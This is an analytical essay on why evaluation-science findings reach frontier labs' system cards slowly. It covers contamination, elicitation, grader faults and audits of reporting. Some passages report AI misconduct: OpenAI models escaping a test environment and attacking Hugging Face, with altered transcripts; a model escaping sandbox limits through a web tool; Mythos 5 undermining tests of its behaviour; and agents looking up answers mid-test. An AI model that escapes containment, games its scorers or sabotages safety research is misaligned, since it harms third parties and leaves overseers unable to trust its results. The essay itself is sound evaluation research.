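# Why findings from evaluation science are slow to change frontier lab practice

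## From a published finding to a lab's evaluation report

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them), run many evaluations on each new model and publish a good share of the results. Evaluation science is the research that checks whether these tests measure what their makers say they measure. It has produced several fairly simple lessons about misleading scores, and critics say labs are slow to adopt them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that peer-reviewed work has flagged faults in such tests for years, while OpenAI retired one prominent coding test only in February 2026. Whether that is slow depends on what counts as adopting a lesson and how the delay is measured.

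Many evaluations are benchmarks: fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Whatever decides that an answer is right is the grader, and it can be a person, a set of software tests or another AI model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the work of a group of government testers, describes automatic grading as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities. Other evaluations have no answer key at all. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. (Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anybody can use Fable; Mythos is for vetted organisations.)

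A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests. It is also called a "model card" or "model report" (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). System cards go back to a 2019 proposal for short documents to accompany trained models, according to Samadi in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*. They are no longer short, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The lab that builds the model writes the card, and it also chooses and runs most of the tests. Anthropic did the majority of its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, though outside evaluators contributed to its judgements on the gravest risks.

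### Two uses of a score

Labs use scores to advertise what a model can do and to judge how dangerous it is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar distinction between developers and regulators who want to know whether a system is safe to deploy and buyers who want to know whether it can do a job.

Each additional point in a model's score helps a lab advertise it. On the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic lists the model's scores beside those of rivals from OpenAI and Google and claims that the model "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences". Companies consult scores like these when they decide which tools to buy.

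A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For these evaluations, the lab specifies what result would be worrying and ties protections to it. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable on two long tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, which supports the company's cautious assumption that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

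Such a finding can cost a lab money and restrict what its customers can use. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the safeguards that came with this, including stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and stricter isolation of the model inside the company. At the same launch, OpenAI added monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the deployed model uses tools, at "significant compute cost". Many of the biology and cybersecurity questions that people put to Fable 5.2 go to a less capable model instead. In the most extreme case, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Its *System Card* (2026) of 7 April reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores and gave the increase in capability as the reason, although Anthropic's written policy on catastrophic risks did not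 require withholding the model.

Labs often use the same scores to market a model and to assess its risks. The Fable 5.2 table on Anthropic's product page includes cybersecurity scores, which suggests that Anthropic sees some benefit in publishing them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows that the coding benchmark, which OpenAI has retired, was a standard figure in model launches and measured abilities that OpenAI also tracks under its policy on severe risks. A high score also burdens a lab mainly when it moves a model across the threshold for being treated as dangerous. Once a lab treats the model that way and has the protections in place, a few more points change little, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may then spend less time on whether the model crossed the threshold.

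The direction of a scoring error therefore matters. A score that is too high makes the product look better than it is and overstates the case for costly safeguards, while one that is too low undersells the model and may lead the lab to release something more dangerous than it believes.

### How a score of 80 percent can be wrong

Benchmark scores reflect both the ability being tested and accidents of the test environment, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), and these accidents can raise or lower a score. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 160 of a benchmark's 200 tasks right would score 80 percent, but that score could overstate or understate its ability.

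Contamination occurs when a model has access, in training or during the test, to the answers or to material that reveals them. Suppose that 40 of the 200 tasks were in the training data along with their solutions, and that the model got all 40 right from memory. It got 120 of the other 160 right, or 75 percent, but its overall score is 80 percent. The inflation can't be detected from the score alone, because a remembered answer earns the same mark as a reasoned one. Contamination particularly distorts comparisons between model generations. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that the training data of later models often include the tests used on earlier models, sometimes with the correct responses.

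The elicitation gap works in the other direction. It is the difference between the score a test records and the score the same model reaches with better prompts and tools, more attempts or more computing. Suppose the invented model failed 20 tasks only because it ran out of its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write before the test stops). With a larger budget, it would have solved 12 of them and scored 86 percent. Safeguards can also cause this gap. During Anthropic's biology tests, refusals tended to lower the scores, so the company took several of its Mythos 5.1 scores from an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse.

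A faulty grader can make a score too high or too low. Suppose a model is scored as solving 160 of 200 tasks, or 80 percent, but the benchmark's software tests rejected 10 correct solutions because they differed from the one the test's author had in mind, and accepted 16 broken ones because the tests checked too little. The model really solved 154 tasks, or 77 percent. If the tests had instead rejected 16 correct solutions and accepted 10 broken ones, it would really have solved 166, or 83 percent. OpenAI found both faults when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

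Even with clean tasks, an ample budget and a perfect grader, the 200 tasks are only a sample of those the benchmark's makers might have written, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different score. This variation is usually measured by the standard error, which for *n* independent tasks of which a model gets a share *p* right is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 200, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval runs from about 74.5 to 85.5 percent. A model that scores 83 percent may therefore be no better than one that scores 80. Sampling error doesn't bias scores up or down, and it matters most when two models' scores, or a score and a threshold, are close together. NIST, the US standards institute, has published methods that often estimate this uncertainty more precisely, and has illustrated them on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks.

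The errors can also offset each other. If contamination adds five points and a tight token budget takes away six, the published 80 is nearly right by luck. A lab that corrects only one error then makes its score less accurate.

### From publication to a release decision

A finding about any of these faults must pass through several steps before it affects a model's release, and it can stall at any of them, for good or bad reasons. First, someone publishes it, such as a group of researchers or a public body. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends, among other things, that test makers prepare for contamination and compare models with statistical methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on draft practices for voluntary adoption and remarked that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Then people on a lab's evaluation team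 have to notice the finding and believe that it applies to their own tests. They change those tests, for example by removing leaked tasks or raising a token budget. The change then reaches the published system card, and finally it may alter what the lab does with the model.

Some findings come from inside a lab, so no outside researcher has to persuade it to act. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model with an unrestricted tool for fetching web pages could run its own code through outside websites and so escape the limits of the test environment. The company restricted the tool for its runs of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, and described the change in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card.

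What a lab does with a lesson falls into four stages of uptake:

1. The lab acknowledges the lesson.
2. It measures the problem in its own tests.
3. It reports the result.
4. It lets the result change a decision, such as whether to release a model, which protections to add or whether to go on trusting a test.

A lab can be at different stages with different lessons, and even with different benchmarks in one document. The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card has examples of all four stages. One of its mathematics benchmarks draws on research abstracts from June 2026, the month the model's training data ends. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not rule out contamination and had not checked for it, but went no further. On a coding benchmark called DeepSWE, staff reviewed failed attempts and found that the hidden tests had rejected valid solutions. This was a start on measuring the problem, though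 Anthropic gave neither a count nor a corrected score. It went further with a set of 71 physics problems, where experts corrected 31 of the problem statements and Anthropic reported scores on the repaired version.

When a lesson about measurement changes a lab's decision, the lab does not always become more cautious. In a test of the model's ability to run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and used simulated people as targets. These objections are reasonable, but they also spared Anthropic a finding of danger.

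Manheim argues that information that changes nobody's actions has no value in a formal sense. On that view, only a changed decision would count as uptake. This seems too strict for tracing a lesson's progress, because customers, regulators and rival labs can act on a correction in a system card even if the lab that made it does nothing more.

Outsiders see mainly what labs report. An evaluation team can admit a fault and measure it without publishing anything, and when a lab explains a decision, it chooses which reasons to give. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that organises published evaluation results, warns that its completeness scores reflect how adequate the reporting is, and that some information about the tests exists only in records of the process. Audits of system cards have the same limit. If a card doesn't mention contamination, that is some evidence that the lab did not check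 for it, but a careful lab with a brief card would look much the same.

### Dating a delay

One can measure the delay from the date a finding is published to the date a lab's system card first shows the change. The cards are dated, and some include dated corrections. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and listed several corrections two days later, including one to the effort setting at which the model had done best on one test. OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, nineteen days after the launch, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added results on the new versions. A lab that wants to revise a published result can evidently do so within days or weeks.

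This method gives an upper limit on the delay, because the lab may have changed its internal tests long before it reported doing so. The starting date also needs care. In its April 2025 card for the model o3, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must select every correct choice. In that format o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35, so the easier format had hidden progress in a dangerous field. Reed and colleagues use the case to show how much a test's format matters. But it would be unfair to count it as a delay, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 card.

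A lab's delay in acting on a finding should be measured in missed releases as well as months. Changing tests within six months of a paper would look quick in older professions such as medicine, where people commonly count the spread of a reform in years, but labs release models much faster than that. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September, which makes four in twelve weeks. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A finding that appeared at the start of June and reached Anthropic's tests in mid-November would have missed at least five releases. Benchmarks also lose their usefulness quickly. By OpenAI's figures, the pass rate of frontier models on the public part of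 SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, so a correction to that benchmark that took a year would have come too late to make much difference.

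## What published reports disclose

Researchers usually score system cards against a checklist to see whether labs follow evaluation science's recommendations on reporting. Several groups have done this since 2025, and their results range from fairly encouraging to dismal, largely because their checklists and scoring rules differ. All of them assessed reporting, the third of the four stages of uptake, and none reran a lab's tests.

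### A standard for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues complained in August 2025 that model reports frequently left out basic details of method. Their paper, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. The eight authors included staff of SecureBio and of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and they consulted 23 experts, some of them at frontier labs.

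STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A lab that followed it would explain which danger each test relates to and what score would be worrying, and would print a sample question. It would give the number of questions and describe how people or software graded the answers. It would name the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and elicitation details such as the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. It would report the uncertainty in the scores and compare them with those of human experts, or explain why it had not. It would also state its conclusion, the evidence that would have led to a different one, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

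The marks are for reporting alone, so a lab can earn all of them for a badly designed test if it describes the test fully. A lab can withhold details that could help an attacker and still get credit if it shows them to an independent body and prints that body's statement in the card.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The labs released these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the results are a baseline and can't show that any lab ignored the standard. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and all three authors, who had also helped write STREAM, settled the differences in meetings. The labs' safety teams had a chance to object.

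Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (a test with human graders calls for different details from one with an automatic grader), which leaves 23 to count. Sixteen of these were met at least in part by one or more reports, including eight that were met in full. No report met the other seven, even in part.

The figure of 16 is generous because it counts the best treatment each criterion received for any test in any of the three reports, and the reports met fewer criteria for individual tests. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological threats. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

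Often one lab had left out what another had published. All three used a version of SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, and the other two did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. Google DeepMind had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so its readers would have seen an improvement without learning that the model had reached expert level. (The experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, which flatters the model on that test.)

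OpenAI could also have warned readers that its virology test, on which o1 and o3 tied, used an easier answer format that might hide a difference between strong models. It was familiar with this idea, since in the same report it clearly explained why it had changed the laboratory-protocol test from multiple choice to open questions.

The seven criteria that no report met include sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would falsify the lab's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest some legitimate reasons for these gaps. Sample questions might reveal dangerous information or leak into training data, and elicitation methods might help attackers or have commercial value. But a lab could publish one redacted question, or show its methods to an outside body, as STREAM allows. The Opus 4 report gives no example from its private set of 33 bioweapons questions, so readers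 can't tell whether the set tests factual recall or the ability to plan.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Many developers disclosed far less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025), a comparison of eight developers, listed tests of cyberattack capability as "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. For tests of automated AI research, it gave the same entry to Meta and xAI as well.

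### Scores without an argument

Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, had already complained about the missing falsification conditions. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) argued that labs publish strong scores on tests of dangerous capabilities and then conclude that the model is safe enough, without explaining how the scores support that conclusion.

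In OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts on three and did well on the fourth, which OpenAI described as close to saturation. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and so had not yet reached its High threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the scores suggested that o3 might already have such capabilities, and OpenAI had not explained why it thought otherwise. OpenAI also ruled out danger from cyberattacks because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. It did not define sufficient success, and its Deep Research system had solved 70 percent of those challenges.

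Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its biology tests, but mostly without explaining what they meant or which tests determined its conclusions. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had called its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on this test without repeating that caveat. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the omission, but it gave none.

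Some of the conclusions were probably right. AI Lab Watch concedes that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, even though the lab did not say what would change its mind. (The post also argues that labs draw out less than their models can do.)

Labs can reply that they weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't reduce the judgement to a rule. Reed and colleagues partly accept this, and ask only for an indicative set of results that would have raised the lab's level of concern, which the lab could revise later. That would take a few paragraphs, so the work involved is unlikely to be what stops labs. Stein-Perlman was reading the same generation of reports as Reed and colleagues, so their agreement is good evidence about the spring of 2025 but weaker evidence about what came after.

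### Contamination and elicitation in a wider sample

STREAM has no criterion on contamination. A lab could satisfy the whole standard without mentioning whether the model had seen the answers.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) reports a wider audit centred on contamination. The researchers registered their plan in advance and gave 41 documents to two coders who had not helped design the study. The coders scored each document on eight items, giving 2 for a full statement, 1 for a mention without the required detail and 0 for no mention. After exclusions, 38 documents remained: 12 system cards, 19 academic papers on benchmarks and 7 reports by third-party evaluators (organisations that test other people's models).

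Only five of the documents (13 percent) fully reported how testers had elicited the model's performance, and two (5 percent) fully covered direct contamination, the presence of the test's own questions and answers in the training data. No system card earned full marks on any of the eight items.

| | System cards (12) | Benchmark papers (19) | Third-party reports (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation: full statement | 0% | 21% | 14% |
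| Elicitation: at least a mention | 100% | 95% | 71% |
| Direct contamination: full statement | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Direct contamination: at least a mention | 0% | 37% | 14% |

Every card mentioned elicitation, but none met the fairly demanding standard for reporting it fully. To earn a 2, a document had to identify the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, runs the task and collects the answer) and give at least two further details, such as the computing budget and the number of attempts. A lab that reported a "single attempt" on an unnamed internal system would get a 1. Angulo and colleagues had predicted that cards would report elicitation better than benchmark papers, but the cards did worse.

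They attribute the cards' poor showing to limited space, since each card has to cover dozens of tests. This is hard to accept, because the cards can run past 200 pages, and the name of a harness and the number of attempts fit on one line.

A better defence of the labs rests on how the coders chose which test to mark. They marked only the first capability score in the body of each document, even if the lab documented a later test much better. Angulo and colleagues wanted to measure typical practice and to make a card with fifty tests comparable to a report on a single one. But the rule is severe for contamination, because a lab that describes its checks on one benchmark in detail gets no credit if the first score in the card comes from another. The zeros therefore mean that no card fully documented its first score, and cards may well have discussed contamination elsewhere.

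Reed and colleagues did nearly the reverse, crediting the best treatment anywhere in three reports. This difference in method probably explains much of the gap between 16 of 23 criteria and none of eight, so reading the two studies as a decline between 2025 and 2026 would be a mistake.

The coders also disagreed a good deal. Angulo and colleagues measured this with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

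κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Averaged over the eight items, with partial credit for near misses, the coders' observed agreement was 0.759 and the agreement expected by chance was 0.693, which gives a kappa of about 0.21. Kappa on individual items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, whereas one coder who marked five documents twice reached 0.84 between the two sets of marks.

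The low kappa values are partly a result of how kappa is calculated. When nearly every mark is a zero, two coders will agree by chance most of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can be very low even when the coders rarely differ. For two of the rarer kinds of contamination, the coders gave the same mark 79 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.00.

The coders did disagree about elicitation, giving the same mark to only 48 percent of the documents. In eleven cases, one coder thought the document had identified its harness and the other did not. One author then settled the disputed marks and gave all eleven documents partial credit. Only five documents earned full marks, so a more lenient reading of those eleven could have raised the 13 percent considerably. Even the first-score rule left room for disagreement, since the coders picked the same benchmark in only 25 of the 35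 documents they both marked.

The finding that system cards disclose least is more reliable than the exact percentages. The coders gave the same mark 75 percent of the time for cards, more often than for papers or third-party reports. But the 12 cards came from only four organisations, so the result could shift if one lab changed its template.

### Settings, access and independence

Elicitation details are also missing from a much larger collection of results. *Evaluation Cards* covers 101,955 published scores, and 96.5 percent of its entries lack at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. Nearly all of them omit the token limit. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the collection has scores from both the developer and someone else. In these cases, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6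 percent of them.

These entries come largely from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, so a blank may only mean that nobody copied the setting across. But without the settings, readers can't work out why reported scores disagree. Scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model.

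Who did the testing, and on what terms, can also affect how far to trust a score. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and third-party evaluators, from 0 to 2 on each of nine components. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for the limits of the findings (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They were lowest for the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes how evaluators were chosen and paid. Seven reports specified resources or access, and three dealt with selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. None stated what change to the model would make its results obsolete, which matters because labs release new versions every few weeks.

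Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, an organisation that said it had no outside review, and justified this, could get full marks for that component, so the low scores reflect only what organisations left out of their reports.

Third-party evaluators were not consistently more open than labs. Three METR reports averaged between 0.78 and 0.89, about the same as OpenAI's cards for o1 and o3-mini, while Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest average, at 1.44. Another Google DeepMind document averaged only 0.56. If organisations left out these details mainly to make a product look good, those with no model to sell should have scored clearly higher. One evaluator whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed gave more ordinary reasons, including a lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough to show the quality of the work.

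### A system card from 2026

Evidence on more recent cards is more limited. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than either rival. This is compatible with the zeros in Angulo and colleagues' table because Simula looked beyond the first score. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, so its reporting did not improve in every respect from one card to the next.

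Outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some relied on Anthropic's internal software or on very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers can't use. Simula found similar practices at other labs.

Simula's sharpest criticism is about emphasis. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic published this result, but under a headline that Simula considered reassuring. On a checklist, Anthropic would get credit for disclosing the result, regardless of how it was presented.

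### Whether a disclosure is true

All these studies take the labs' statements on trust. If a lab reports a generous token budget, readers can't tell from the card whether the figure is accurate or the lab misread its own logs. Angulo and colleagues concede that their own proposed disclosure form makes "an absent claim conspicuous, not a false one impossible". They also worry that labs could write "controlled" on all five contamination lines of such a form without evidence.

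Checking a claim requires access to the lab that made it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that internal records and test transcripts may reveal that a lab tried only weak attacks on its safeguards or left part of the system untested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" only for outside assessments with "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that definition, none of the studies of system cards is an audit.

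Giving outside investigators access to a lab can change the account of an event. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cyber evaluation's test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's first disclosure said the models attacked to get the test's solutions. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor then spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the models had mainly been trying to find out how the scorer worked. Angulo and colleagues record the disagreement without resolving it. The investigators had relied on OpenAI for the technical details of the attack.

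## Contamination: from word-overlap checks to answers found during the test

One of the first large studies of contamination was OpenAI's study of its own model, GPT-3. The 2020 paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown, Mann and colleagues, has a long section on test questions that had ended up in the training data. So outside critics did not have to persuade the labs that a model may have seen the answers. Labs have been slower to work out how much the leaked questions matter and to keep up with new ways for answers to reach a model.

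Suppose that a model has seen a share *c* of a test's items. Its reported score *S* is then

*S* = *c* × (score on seen items) + (1 − *c*) × (score on unseen items)

If a model has seen 20 percent of the test items and gets 95 percent of those right, but only 75 percent of the others, its overall score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 75 = 79 percent. The 75 percent measures how it handles new problems, so the overall score is inflated by four points. That inflation is the share seen (0.2) multiplied by the gap between the two scores (20 points), so even a large leak inflates the score little if the model gains little from it. Labs usually publish only the overall score, so testers have to estimate the share seen and the gap.

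### Searching the training data

One way to estimate *c* is to look for the test in the training data. Researchers search for runs of consecutive words that occur in both. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 with runs of 13 words, and went through all four stages of uptake in one paper. It had meant to remove the matches before training, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead scored GPT-3 again on only the questions without a match. On most benchmarks the score hardly changed. They put an asterisk beside two results that the overlap might have inflated, and dropped several benchmarks because almost all of their text was in the training data.

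Test questions are easier to find in training data if they carry a label. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark organised by Google researchers, has a canary string in its files, a random sequence of characters that marks a document for exclusion from training. But OpenAI found in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had still got into GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of GPT-4's reported results. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it dropped documents that contained BIG-bench's string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. A canary doesn't help if somebody copies a question onto another website without the string.

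Overlap checks also miss reworded test questions. In 2023, a group at Berkeley trained a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, on rephrased test questions that these checks failed to catch. The model's scores rose to the level of GPT-4, according to Angulo and colleagues.

Two years later Anthropic ran into the same problem. It had removed documents from Opus 4.5's training data if they contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, or if more than 40 percent of their 20-token sequences also appeared in a test. It then noticed odd answers from the model on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. On one question, which asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, the model made a mistake in its working, arrived at 27,903/32,768, and wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The actual sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct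 answer to the question. Anthropic investigated and found that rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by other models had all passed through its filters.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 99.79 percent on the 2025 AIME and warned that contamination might have inflated the score, though it had no fix for the problem. By April, it considered the AIME saturated, and it tested Claude Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended.

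### Testing a model's memory

A question can be in the training data without the model having memorised it. Testers use memory probes to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. For example, they may check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a question's exact wording, or whether it answers correctly when it could not have worked the answer out.

Anthropic used a probe of the second kind on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some of the answers had leaked online and probably reached the training data. Without search tools or time to reason, Mythos Preview still got 24.0 percent of the questions right. In some of its longer responses, the model had clearly deduced the answer from general knowledge, so Anthropic preferred the figure for short responses, 15.1 percent, as an upper bound on memorisation.

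With its tools, the model scored 86.9 percent. If it had seen 15.1 percent of the questions and got all of them right, the formula gives (86.9 − 15.1) / 0.849, or 84.6 percent, for the rest. The leak would then have raised the score by about two points, assuming the leaked questions were of ordinary difficulty. That is a small correction to a score that many readers might otherwise have thrown out. A probe like this can still miss some contamination, because a model that can't answer a leaked question on the spot may still remember where to look for the answer.

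### Writing new questions

Testers can also estimate the score on unseen items by writing new ones. In 2024, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, wrote more than a thousand arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school-level questions, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private. Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 13 percent in the first version of the company's paper and up to 8 percent in a later one. Frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little sign of such a drop, so those labs had little reason to change their practice in response.

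Anthropic later used the method on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, after finding most of its question-and-answer pairs in Mythos Preview's training data. Staff altered 100 questions or images to change the answer, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed much to the scores.

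That is probably right, but the test was weak. The higher scores on the new versions suggest that they were a little easier or that chance played a part. If they were easier, that could have hidden a modest effect of memorization. A score of 86 percent on 100 questions also has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

OpenAI got a much more dramatic result in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *path to astra* cites "contamination concerns" as the reason for building a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39 percent on this test, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on the launch.

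The 61 points should not all be attributed to memory. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, and with only 20 of them the standard error could be as much as 11 points. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which it could hardly have remembered. OpenAI still rated the model Critical for cyber capability, so the lower score did not exempt Astra from any safeguards.

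### Five routes to an answer

Fresh questions don't solve every problem either. Angulo and colleagues (2026) classify contamination into five kinds, ordered so that each remains after the usual remedy for the one before.

| Kind | What the model has had access to | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test's own questions or answers, in any wording | A public benchmark copied into the training data | Keep the test private; remove copies |
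| Derivative | The material from which the questions were written | A private genetics test based on published case reports | Control the sources; require several to be combined |
| Temporal | The outcome that the model is supposed to predict | A "prediction" of a gene's role that scientists confirmed before training ended | Ask about matters still unresolved at that date |
| Distributional | Many other problems with the same pattern | New word problems on an old template | Change names and numbers, add irrelevant clauses, and compare scores |
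| Acquired | Answers that it picks up during the test | An answer key on a public website | Isolate the test, clean its environment and read the transcripts |

Keeping a test set private only helps keep the test itself out of the training data. Even if the genetics test in the table were private, the case reports behind it would still be in any large crawl of the web. If its makers used only unpublished sources, a later discovery could reveal the answers before the model's training ended. Even if they wrote the whole test after that date, the questions might follow a pattern that the model had practised thousands of times. A model with web access can also search for the answers during the test.

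Derivative contamination is arguably not always a fault, since a doctor who has read the case reports is a better doctor. Angulo and colleagues accept this and define contamination relative to what the score is supposed to measure, so prior access matters if it lets the model score well without using the claimed ability. The distinction is important for dangerous-capability evaluations. A model that recalls a published virology protocol can pass it on to an attacker, so its memory is part of the danger. Memorising that the answer to question 12 is "C" raises the model's score without helping an attacker.

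Distributional contamination is a particular worry for tests of safeguards, because a lab may train a model to resist the same attacks it later uses in testing. As a precaution, OpenAI drew half the prompts in its fixed tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of refusing) from an attacking model that had supplied none of the training data, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training.

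### Answers found during the test

Acquired contamination has become a serious problem only with agents, which are models that can search the web, run code and open files. Sometimes the answer is already in the test environment. A coding task may come with the project's full version history, including the later change that fixed the bug. In other cases, the agent finds the benchmark and its answers on the web. In the rarest cases, the agent breaks out of the test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

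Benchmark makers can't rule any of this out in advance, because it depends on which tools a lab gives the model and what the model does with them during the test. Angulo and colleagues therefore want labs to report on acquired contamination for each run. They don't count telling the model not to look for answers as a control, because a test's integrity shouldn't depend on whether the model follows instructions. Reading transcripts works for milder cases. It is less reliable after a breakout, and in the July incident the transcripts had been altered.

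When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam with web access, it blocked websites known to discuss the questions. It also used another Claude model to check every transcript for signs that Opus 4.6 had found an answer on such a site. Staff reviewed the flagged cases and marked the confirmed ones wrong. On 17 February 2026, after an improved detector had found three more cases, Anthropic revised the model's card to lower the score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent.

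The BrowseComp correction followed on 6 March. For Opus 4.6 working alone, the improved detector flagged three more "unintended solutions". Anthropic marked them wrong without running the questions again, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. For a version in which one model directs several others, the detector flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the system got eight of them right legitimately. The score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen by almost 0.9 points, so the stricter-looking method would have understated what the system could do.

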